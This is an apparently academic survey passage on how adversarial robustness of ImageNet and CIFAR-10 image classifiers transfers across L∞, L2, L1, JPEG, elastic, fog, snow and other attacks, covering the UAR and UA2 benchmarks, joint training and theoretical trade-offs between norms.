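Training a network against L∞ or L2 attacks usually makes it somewhat more robust to other attacks, though much less than training against those other attacks directly. Training against snow or wood grain attacks gives almost no protection against L∞ or L2 attacks. To measure how much robustness carries over, researchers need a way to compare attacks whose budgets are in different units.

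### Calibrating the attacks

The 2020 version of *Unforeseen Adversaries* measures an attack's strength by its *Adversarial Training Accuracy* (ATA), the best accuracy that any network trained against that attack reaches at a given test budget. The training budget may differ from the test budget, because that sometimes gives higher accuracy. The network is always a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100, so that everyone measures strength on the same scale.

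The researchers then chose six budgets per attack. They started with the largest budget at which a trained network still came within three points of the 87% it would score on unaltered images. They doubled this budget repeatedly until accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people, then kept the six budgets whose ATA values best matched those for L∞. The table gives these values for L∞ and the four attacks recommended in 2019.

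| Attack | Weakest budget | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Strongest budget | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 66.9 | 40.1 | 12.9 | 60.5 |
| L1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 68.9 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 67.5 |
| JPEG | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 59.4 |
| Elastic | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 67.1 |
| Fog | 85.8 | 83.8 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 74.9 |

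The match is close for the weaker budgets and poor for the strongest ones, especially for fog. The next step corrects for this. A network's *Unforeseen Attack Robustness*, or UAR, against attack A is

UAR(A) = 100 × [ sum of the network's accuracies at the six budgets ] / [ sum of the six ATA values ]

The denominator of the UAR is 362.8 for L∞ (six times 60.5) and 449.6 for fog (six times 74.9). A network that averages 40% accuracy under both attacks therefore scores 66 against L∞ but only 53 against fog, because adversarial training can achieve higher accuracy against fog than against L∞. The ATA values are published, so anyone can calculate a UAR from six tests without training a network.

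A network with a UAR of 100 against an attack does as well as one trained directly against it, but is still far from immune. A network that kept the ordinary 86.7% accuracy under every L∞ attack would score 143. The lower end of the scale also varies between attacks. An ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, with its answers restricted to the 100 classes, scores 25 against elastic but 2 against JPEG, so an elastic score of 25 does not indicate a defence.

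The weaker budgets also count for more, because accuracies are higher there. Accuracies at the three weakest L∞ budgets make up 67% of the denominator. A network that matched the best trained networks at those three budgets and failed on every image at the other three would score 67.

The mean of a network's UAR scores over the six held-out attacks of 2020 (L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor) is its mUAR.

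### How a narrow range of budgets misleads

The attacks are tested at six budgets because testing at only one or two can give the wrong answer. For example, at the four weakest budgets in the table, the best networks average 77.5% against L∞ and 80.1% against JPEG, so L∞ looks harder to defend against. At the two strongest, they average 26.5% against L∞ and 18.0% against JPEG, so JPEG looks harder.

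Testing a defence against only weak attacks can also mislead. Kang and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks with a very large budget of 9,600 and attacked it with elastic warps. It seemed well defended against small warps, so testing only those would have suggested that L2 robustness transfers to elastic attacks. With large warps, the robustness did not transfer. In their May 2019 paper, they also deliberately limited their own results to ranges of unequal strength, which made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they did in the full results.

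Testing at a single budget is still common, even for ordinary Lp attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that nearly every published defence they tested changed place in the AutoAttack rankings when the budget changed. Under L2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places, and under L∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Accuracy falls at different rates for different networks, so the curves of accuracy against budget can cross. Scionis and colleagues use attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives the whole curve at once. They then rank defences by how far their curves lie below the best accuracy any defence reaches at each budget. They did this only for Lp norms, but rankings under elastic or fog attacks should also depend on the budget.

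### The first transfer experiments

For the May 2019 paper, Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet-100 against five kinds of attack (L∞, L2, L1, JPEG and elastic), each at six or seven budgets. They tested every network against all 32 combinations of attack and budget. ATA did not exist yet, so they drew only conclusions that would hold regardless of how the budgets of different attacks were matched.

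One such conclusion is that elastic training at large budgets (4 or more) lowered accuracy against every other attack, while generally improving it against strong elastic attacks. Relabelling the budgets cannot explain this result, because the scores moved in opposite directions.

This result is easy to overstate because the comparison seems to be with milder elastic training, not an undefended network. In the 2020 version, networks trained against elastic at budgets of 2, 4 and 8 scored 37, 36 and 31 against L∞, while an ordinary network scored 7.3. Strong elastic training therefore protected against L∞ less than mild elastic training did, but still more than ordinary training.

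Kang and colleagues also paired L2-trained networks with L∞-trained ones and called L2 training "weakly better". At each of five strengths, the L2-trained network was slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks and more accurate against all the other attacks.

The August 2019 version covered 87 networks and added fog, snow and Gabor attacks. Fog differed from the other attacks because only networks trained directly against it had a high UAR on it.

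The 2020 version narrowed this to 48 networks and eight attacks, and gave the clearest comparison of the two common kinds of training. Budgets are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, budget 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
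| L∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, budget 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

Stronger L∞ training improved robustness to every attack up to a budget of 4. Beyond 8, the L∞ score kept rising up to 16, but mUAR fell, from 42.3 to 31.8 by a budget of 32. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would pick the network trained at 16 over the one trained at 4, and lose accuracy on ordinary photographs and robustness to nearly every other attack.

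L2 training had no such turning point within the range tested. It raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, and its scores levelled off at the largest budgets. L2 training also transferred better to L∞ attacks than L∞ training did to L2 attacks. Against L∞, the network trained at an L2 budget of 2,400 scored 79.6, only three points less than the network trained at an L∞ budget of 8. Against L2, the L∞-trained network scored 16.5 points less than the L2-trained one.

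An mUAR of 50.7 is still only about half of what direct training achieves. Networks trained against a particular attack always had a UAR above 80 on that attack, and often above 90. L2 training substantially improved the scores on every held-out attack except fog, but the average may overstate this protection because L1 and JPEG make up a third of mUAR and both are similar to L2 attacks.

### Training against two attacks at once

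The researchers also trained networks against two attacks at once. At each training step, they made both attacked versions of an image and trained the network on whichever had the higher loss, a rule they took from Tramèr and Boneh. This takes twice as much computation as training against one attack.

Training against L∞ and L2 together raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. Pairing L∞ with L1 or elastic attacks gave worse results. The table compares some of these networks with networks trained only on the second attack in the pair.

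| Trained against | UAR, L∞ | UAR, the second attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 at 306,000 | 59 | 87 |
| L∞ at 8 and L1 at 306,000 | 44 | 62 |
| Elastic at 2 | 37 | 68 |
| L∞ at 4 and elastic at 2 | 68 | 63 |
| Elastic at 4 | 36 | 81 |
| L∞ at 8 and elastic at 4 | 35 | 65 |
| Elastic at 8 | 31 | 91 |
| L∞ at 16 and elastic at 8 | 69 | 43 |

In the first pair, adding L∞ attacks to training made the network less robust to L∞ attacks. For comparison, training against L∞ alone at a budget of 8 gives a score of 82.6. In the August 2019 version, the researchers reported that jointly trained networks overfitted, meaning they fitted the attacked training images closely but did worse on new ones.

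The L∞ scores in the elastic rows are also strangely uneven, going from 68 to 35 and back to 69 as the budgets rise. The middle network looks like a poor elastic-trained network, and the last one like a poor L∞-trained network. Perhaps some networks learned to resist mainly one of the two attacks. With only three networks per pair, this could also be bad luck in training.

Joint training can help against several attacks at once. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, used the same highest-loss rule on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: L2, L∞, stAdv (the original warping attack) and ReColor, which shifts an image's colours. The resulting network classified 37.4% of images correctly under all four attacks, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on L2. Because the network had seen all four attacks in training,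 this result doesn't measure its robustness to unforeseen ones.

Adding an attack to training can lower a network's accuracy under attacks that were left out. A network trained only on L2 attacks had 28.4% accuracy under L∞ attacks. When Dai and colleagues trained a network on both L2 and stAdv attacks, accuracy under stAdv rose from 2.1% to 57.2%, but accuracy under L∞ fell to 11.2%.

Training on attacks one after another has a similar drawback, because a network that learns to resist a new attack can quickly lose its resistance to an old one. Dai and colleagues trained the L2-trained network further on stAdv alone, then on L∞ alone, then on ReColor alone. Its accuracy under stAdv rose to 54.5% after the first round, then fell to 11.2% after the second and 3.9% after the third. These results are without the remedy that their paper also describes.

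### The 2023 benchmark

For the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues replaced mUAR with a simpler score, *Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy* (UA2). It is a network's average robust accuracy over the eight core attacks, each at a single budget. There are low, medium and high versions, and "UA2" alone means medium. Unlike mUAR, UA2 does not divide by ATA, so it needs no calibration networks, but an attack that defeats every network hardly affects the ranking. The two scores are on different scales and cover different attacks, and UA2 includes neither L1 nor fog.

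The last section's average accuracies for the three ResNet-50s under optimised distortions are UA2 scores. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because the L2-trained network (budget 5) scored higher than the L∞-trained one (8/255). The results for individual attacks make that recommendation look less well supported.

| Attack | Ordinary | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
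|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| UA2 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

The L2-trained network's lead comes entirely from JPEG. Over the other seven attacks, it averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained network averages 10.4%. JPEG is also the attack most like an L2 attack, as the section on it explained. These figures support the claim that L2 training protects better against JPEG attacks, but not the claim that it generalises better to unfamiliar attacks.

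Both kinds of training helped at least a little against every attack in the table. The gains were smallest against Kaleidoscope and Gabor, which cover the picture with something new. This fits the earlier results for fog, but snow also draws over the picture, and both networks did fairly well against it.

Kaufmann and colleagues also varied the strength of the training. With L∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, UA2 rose from 6.4% to 7.9% and then 10.0%. Each increase in budget also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, which fell from 69.1% to 54.5% overall. The rise in UA2 is consistent with the 2020 finding that strong L∞ training hurts, because the decline in 2020 began only beyond a budget of 8/255, the largest tested in 2023.

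Results on other datasets are mixed. On ImageNet-100, L2 training again scored higher than L∞ training, with a UA2 of 25.0% against 17.5%, but the L2 training used a large budget and gave accuracy eight points lower on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, one comparison gave 45.8% for L2 and 41.5% for L∞. With a thousand times more training images, made by an image generator, the two scored about the same, at 51.2% and 51.5%.

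Lp training also helps ConvNeXt, a newer design than the ResNet-50. An ordinary ConvNeXt with 89 million parameters had a UA2 of 9.7%, while a base-sized ConvNeXt trained against L∞ attacks reached 22.3%. The L∞-trained network's accuracy was 30.2% against snow and 47.9% against wood, but only 2.5% against Kaleidoscope.

### Twelve attacks tested against each other

Most of these experiments start from L∞ or L2 training. Dai and colleagues also trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 against each of twelve attacks and tested each network against all twelve. The attacks were L∞ at 8/255, L2 at 0.5, stAdv, ReColor and the eight core attacks of 2023 at medium strength. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the networks trained without the paper's own method. Figures in bold are for the attack used in training, and the last column averages the other eleven.

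| Trained on | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | ReColor | stAdv | Elastic | Snow | Gabor | Pixel | Wood | Glitch | Kaleid. | Other eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | **51** | 59 | 54 | 56 | 6 | 51 | 37 | 69 | 21 | 64 | 76 | 39 | 48 |
| L2 | 29 | **70** | 64 | 34 | 1 | 45 | 25 | 67 | 15 | 71 | 80 | 30 | 42 |
| JPEG | 22 | 56 | **73** | 35 | 1 | 40 | 21 | 69 | 11 | 74 | 78 | 28 | 39 |
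| ReColor | 7 | 37 | 45 | **67** | 0 | 36 | 37 | 56 | 8 | 61 | 77 | 32 | 36 |
| stAdv | 0 | 5 | 11 | 6 | **56** | 76 | 58 | 18 | 6 | 77 | 54 | 43 | 32 |
| Elastic | 0 | 1 | 11 | 8 | 8 | **79** | 54 | 25 | 9 | 73 | 50 | 33 | 25 |
| Pixel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 15 | 37 | 58 | **88** | 38 | 68 | 16 | 22 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 41 | 39 | 6 | 43 | 34 | **92** | 15 |
| Glitch | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 24 | 49 | 12 | 32 | **91** | 17 | 15 |
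| Snow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 15 | **92** | 30 | 7 | 31 | 48 | 22 | 14 |
| Wood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 34 | 39 | 18 | 3 | **93** | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| Gabor | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 17 | **92** | 9 | 18 | 42 | 12 | 10 |

Each of the six networks at the bottom resisted the attack it was trained on almost perfectly. The one trained on wood, for instance, kept 93% accuracy under wood attacks, compared with 94% on unaltered images. But none of the six reached 0.5% accuracy against L∞, L2 or stAdv, so each seems to have learned to ignore only one particular kind of pattern.

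Protection often transfers in only one direction. Training on L∞ gave 51% accuracy against elastic attacks, but training on elastic gave 0.02% against L∞. The same is true of stAdv and elastic, even though both warp the image. Training on stAdv gave 76% accuracy against elastic attacks, nearly as high as the 79% from training on elastic, but training on elastic gave only 8% against stAdv, probably because stAdv is a much stronger attack at this budget. L2 and JPEG are the exception, with 64% accuracy in one direction and 56% in the other.

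L∞ training did better than L2 here, averaging 48% on the other attacks compared with 42%. The difference in budgets probably explains this. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget in this test. The L∞-trained network therefore had harder training, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered images (86%, compared with 91% for L2). The 2023 comparison that favoured L2 on CIFAR-10 used an L2 budget of 1. Which norm transfers better seems to depend on how strong each attack is in training, and nobody has settled the question with properly matched budgets.

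The averages also don't show how little this training helps against an attacker who can choose which attack to use. For each image, Dai and colleagues checked whether a network survived all twelve attacks. The L∞-trained network did so on 1.3% of images, and no other network in the table did so on more than 0.1%.

Transfer between attacks also depends on the dataset, so a result on one dataset is a poor guide to another. Dai and colleagues repeated part of the work on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. There, an L∞-trained network kept 61.3% accuracy under stAdv, compared with 6.3% on CIFAR-10, and classified 50.3% of images correctly under all four attacks tested. Larger pictures of very different objects may be easier to defend, or the same stAdv budget may be weaker on them.

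### How reliable are these results?

A weak attack can only overstate robustness, so a finding of poor transfer would hold under a stronger one. If a network trained against snow attacks has no accuracy left under L∞ attacks, its accuracy cannot fall further. High transfer figures are upper limits, because a stronger attack could lower them.

Some of these scores may be too high. The 2019 and 2020 attacks all aimed for a random wrong label, whereas a real attacker could usually choose the easiest one. These attacks, and those behind UA2, also rely on simple gradient methods, which can get stuck. The 2020 researchers found that using 50 steps instead of 200 made little difference, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that restarting their attacks from different random points changed UA2 by only about 0.1 points. But neither check would reveal an attack that gets stuck every time.

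DINOv2 shows what this can do to a ranking. It had the highest UA2 in the main comparison, 27.7%, although nobody had trained it against attacks. But its apparent robustness to L∞ attacks vanished under stronger ones, as the first section described. On ImageNet-100 the error was even larger: the same kind of check took its accuracy from 39.7% to 0.0%. (One summary table in the 2023 version gives DINOv2 an L∞ accuracy of 27.7%, which looks like its UA2 score in the wrong column.)

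Kaufmann and colleagues reran only the L∞ attack, so nobody knows how far the UA2 score would fall. The JPEG figure is the most suspicious because DINOv2 kept 14.3% accuracy under JPEG attacks, close to its false L∞ figure of 15.3%, while the other large networks without adversarial training had 0.0% against both. If the true JPEG figure is also zero, UA2 drops to 25.9%, about the same as an L∞-trained vision transformer's 25.8%, and DINOv2 loses its lead even if the other seven scores are correct. The stronger methods could be adapted to all eight attacks, since each adjusts numbers within an L∞ or L2 limit.

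The ResNet-50 comparisons are probably more reliable. The same check lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy by only five points, so ordinary PGD had worked fairly well against it. Strong attacks may be easier to find for adversarially trained networks than for DINOv2, though this too has been checked only for L∞.

In the human labelling study from the first section, people could still recognise most images altered by the 2023 attacks, so unrecognisable images probably don't explain the poor transfer. Kaufmann and colleagues used images from 200 ImageNet classes and took the majority answer of four people, which was right for about nine in ten attacked images. (They give the average as 91.2%, but their figures for the eight attacks average 90.8%.) For Kaleidoscope, the majority answer was right for 93.0% of images, while all three ResNet-50s scored below 1%.

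Glitch is again the exception, because people marked 16.0% of its images as too corrupted or ambiguous, so networks should not be expected to do as well on it. The task was also fairly easy, since people were told that one of the labels offered was correct, and they were asked not to mark an image as corrupted unless they had to. No similar study covers the strongest budgets of 2019 and 2020, which were large enough to make the attacks plainly visible. For some of those attacks, such as the thickest fog, direct training shows that the images still held enough information for a network to classify them. There is no such evidence for the largest JPEG budget, where the best trained network scored 1.1%.

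## Why do defences built for one Lp norm fail on other attacks?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why robustness to one attack carries over poorly to others. The attacked images may lie outside the training distribution, or different attacks may require the network to rely on different features. Pixel distance may be a poor measure of how different two images look to people. The network may also overfit to the attack used in training. These explanations are compatible, and no single one accounts for the results on L1, JPEG, elastic and fog attacks.

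### Images outside the trained set

Training against L∞ attacks with a budget of 8 covers only images in which no value changes by more than 8. Standard inequalities determine how much of another norm's perturbation set this includes. For any change δ to an image with d values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖₂ ≤ d · ‖δ‖∞

The three norms are equal when only one value changes, and furthest apart when every value changes by the same amount. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388.

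The pixel range gives a tighter limit for L1. No value can change by more than 255, and ‖δ‖₂² is at most ‖δ‖∞ · ‖δ‖₁, so an L1 change of size B has an L2 length of at most √(255B). The table shows the largest budget at which the set of perturbations allowed in training is certain to contain every possible attack.

| Trained against | L∞ attacks | L2 attacks | L1 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, budget 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
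| L2, budget 2,400 | about 6.2 | 2,400 | about 22,600 |

This fits the finding that L2 training transfers better to L∞ than L∞ training does to L2. The L2 set contains nearly all of a typical L∞ set, as well as the weakest L1 attacks of 2019 (budget 9,562.5).

But transfer in the other direction is much better than containment predicts. The network trained against L∞ at 8 had a UAR of 72 against L2 attacks, whose budgets went up to 4,800. This may be partly because L2 attacks often spread their changes across the image. A change with an L2 length of 2,400 alters each value by only about 6 if it is spread evenly.

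In *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p≥1*, Croce and Hein (2019) tested whether adversarial examples made under one norm also fall within the budget for another. They attacked ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. None of the L1 adversarial examples fell within the L∞ budget, or vice versa. The share of L2 examples within the L∞ budget was 100% for MNIST, 16% for CIFAR-10 and 0.3% for traffic signs.

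L∞ training seems to help even against attacks well outside the set it covers. In tests by Shirian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with an L1 budget of 4, APGD-L1 succeeded on 96.0% of images against an ordinary ResNet-18, 28.5% against an L∞-trained vision transformer and 8.7% against an L1-trained network, although the networks differ in design. The tests with caps in the section on L1 showed that the attacks that still succeeded often needed large changes to individual values, which is the most direct evidence that leaving the L∞ set matters.

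### Robustness between L1 and L∞

Croce and Hein also proved that resisting both L1 and L∞ attacks gives some robustness to every Lp norm in between. Suppose a classifier's answer stays the same for all L1 changes up to ε₁ and all L∞ changes up to ε∞, where neither set contains the other. The smallest Lp change that lies outside both sets then has size

( ε∞ᵖ + (ε₁ − ε∞)ᵖ / (d − 1)ᵖ⁻¹ )^(1/p)

This holds for any classifier, but the guarantee is weak because it shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

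A much better one is available if the classifier is *affine* near the image, meaning that its scores are linear functions of the pixel values plus constants. The boundary between two labels is then flat. If all of the L1 set and all of the L∞ set are on the same side of a flat boundary, so is every blend of an image from one with an image from the other. The classifier is therefore safe on the *convex hull* of the two sets, which contains all such blends. The smallest Lp change outside the hull has size

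ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q)

where α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, and 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L2, this is close to √(ε₁ · ε∞), and the number of pixels no longer matters.

The table gives the guaranteed L2 distance for a CIFAR-10 image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, ε₁ at 2 and ε∞ at 2/255.

| Reasoning | Safe L2 distance |
|---|---|
| norm inequalities alone | 0.036 |
| both sets together | 0.037 |
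| convex hull, affine classifier | 0.125 |

Many neural networks are built from ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of images into regions and is affine within each. These regions are usually small, so Croce and Hein used a training method that moves the region boundaries away from the training images in both L1 and L∞ distance. On CIFAR-10, they certified 35.4% of images against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, while no other method they compared certified more than 2%. But the attack budgets were small, and accuracy on unaltered images was only 53.0%.

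Certificates for a single norm transferred worst to other norms. One MNIST network had certificates against L∞ attacks for 95.6% of images but none against L1 or L2 attacks. Yet its error rate under actual L1 attacks was only 3.6%, so a missing certificate doesn't show that an attack exists.

### Conflicts between attacks

A stronger claim is that resisting one attack can make a network worse at resisting another. Tramèr and Boneh proved this for a simple artificial task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

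- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d and α is a constant.

Each weak feature on its own gives almost no information about the label, but the sum of the weak features is very informative. The table compares two simple rules for p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 2, which gives η = 0.02.

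| Rule | No attack | L∞ attack, budget 0.04 | L1 attack, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign of the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| sign of the sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves their average sum from 200 to −200 when y is +1, but it can barely move the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but change the sum of the weak ones by only 2.

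No classifier can do well against both attacks. Suppose the L∞ attack makes the weak features of an example labelled +1 look like those of a −1 example, and the L1 attack reverses the strong feature of an example labelled −1. Both examples now have a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1, and they follow exactly the same distribution. A classifier has to treat them alike although their labels differ, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to exactly 100%. The average is 50%, which it could also get by always answering +1.

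Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ attacks combined with rotation and translation. They arrange the features in a grid and let the attacker move the strong feature to any of N positions. A classifier that depends on it is then vulnerable to movement, and one that ignores it is vulnerable to L∞ changes. The average error is at least ½ minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N.

The proof works because the attacks turn examples with different labels into the same input. That can't happen to photographs that people still label correctly under both attacks, since people are then a classifier that resists both. Any conflict for such photographs must come from what networks learn, not from the task. This is an inference, but Tramèr and Boneh also caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data, and suggest that networks rely on superficial statistics that behave similarly.

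### How large is the conflict in practice?

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks against several attacks at once, using the highest-loss rule from the last section. The first table gives accuracy on MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. In the last column, the attacker can choose the norm separately for each image.

| Trained against | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Any of the three |
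|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| all three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

If one network matched the best specialist against each attack, and its errors under the different attacks fell on the same images, it would reach 71.8% in the last column. The jointly trained network is 19 points below that.

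Gradient masking accounts for part of that gap. The L∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy under L2 PGD, higher than the L2-trained network's 74.7%, but only 11.3% once Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that don't use gradients. Its brightness thresholds, described in the section on L1, kept PGD from finding the L1 and L2 changes that fool the network. The jointly trained network learned to mask its gradients in the same way. PGD therefore produced weak L1 and L2 examples during training, so the network reached a low training loss without becoming robust.

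On CIFAR-10, the cost of joint training was much smaller. The budgets were 4/255 for L∞ and 2,000/255 for L1.

| Trained against | L∞ | L1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| both | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the jointly trained network is only five points below the best possible result of 66.2%. Training on L1 attacks alone gave 53.4% accuracy against L∞ attacks, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network. Unlike in the artificial task, robustness to one of these attacks doesn't rule out robustness to the other.

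The jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they couldn't learn features that resist both attacks. If so, more training data might reduce the conflict, though their experiments didn't test this.

They also let the attacker mix two attacks, for example by using half the L∞ budget and half the allowed rotation. This lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L∞ with L1 had a smaller effect on CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

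For a linear classifier, a mixture of two Lp attacks is no more effective than the stronger one, because it blends changes that each leave the classifier's answer unchanged. This convex-hull argument doesn't apply to rotation, because a picture rotated by 15° is not a blend of the original and the same picture rotated by 30°. It shouldn't apply to elastic warps either, for the same reason.

### Pixel distance and what people see

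Few researchers seem to have checked whether Lp limits keep an attacked image looking like the original. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and half used them because other papers did.

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that two images can look alike despite a large Lp distance, as with the slightly shifted edge in the section on elastic attacks, or look different despite a small one. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite Sharif and colleagues' finding that L∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably make people mislabel CIFAR-10 images.

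Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19 with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same L2 length was invisible. On the 0-to-255 scale, 19 is about 4,850, close to the largest L2 budget (4,800) in the 2020 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper.

This makes it hard to fix poor transfer by training with a bigger budget. Moving a full-height black-and-white edge by one pixel gives an L2 change of about 6,600, and an L2 set large enough to include that harmless shift would also include the pineapple. The two examples use different pictures, but the same problem arises whenever some harmless change is larger than some change of class, because any budget will then either leave out the harmless change or include the change of class.

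A network trained with too large a budget can become *excessively invariant*, meaning it ignores changes that matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that ordinary networks already do this to some extent. The researchers could alter the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet picture without changing the network's internal activations.

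Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) used a simple example to connect the problem to Lp defences in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose an MNIST classifier first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. It resists L∞ attacks very well because most pixels start near 0 or 1, so small changes don't move them across the threshold. But if someone adds strokes with a brightness of 0.4 to turn a 1 into a 4, a person sees a 4, while the first step turns the new strokes black and leaves the classifier with the original 1.

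### Breaking a certified defence

Tramèr and colleagues showed that this happens to real defences. For each MNIST digit, they searched the training images of other classes for the closest match, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the digit towards that match as far as the budget allowed. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

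| Attack | Digits whose label changed for people |
|---|---|
| changing a few pixels (26 on average) | 55% |
| L∞, budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L∞, budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L∞, budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

One published defence was certified to classify at least 87% of MNIST test images correctly under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time, and on the digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that no change within that limit alters the true label.

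Training with larger L∞ budgets made the problem worse. On digits altered by 0.3 or more, networks trained with a budget of 0.2 already agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

These budgets are very large for photographs, since 0.3 is about 77/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks had become robust to such large changes. Excessive invariance probably matters less at 4/255 or 8/255. It could help explain why L∞ training at 16/255 and 32/255 lowered robustness to other attacks on ImageNet-100, but nobody has tested this directly.

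Replacing the norm with a better distance is hard. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a distance which always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because such a distance could classify any picture by its nearest labelled neighbour. An imperfect distance may still be useful. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.94 between one learned distance and how visible people found various attacks, although *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* also cautions against distances from neural networks.

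### Training that fits only one attack

Some attacks succeed even within the norm and budget used in training, so geometry alone can't explain every failure. As the section on L1 described, a network trained on SLIDE with a fixed share of changed values learned to resist only the kind of L1 change that SLIDE produced, not other L1 attacks with the same budget. In a more extreme case, the networks that Dai and colleagues trained on snow or wood grain had almost no robustness to L∞ attacks.

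Kaufmann and colleagues found that Lp robustness and robustness to unforeseen attacks were correlated among adversarially trained networks. The explanation above would not predict this on its own, because it implies that L∞ training does nothing for elastic or snow attacks. The correlation could arise without a direct link if larger or better-trained networks do better at both. But stronger L∞ training also raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy under the eight core attacks without changing the network's design. A weakness that all these attacks exploit would better explain this result.

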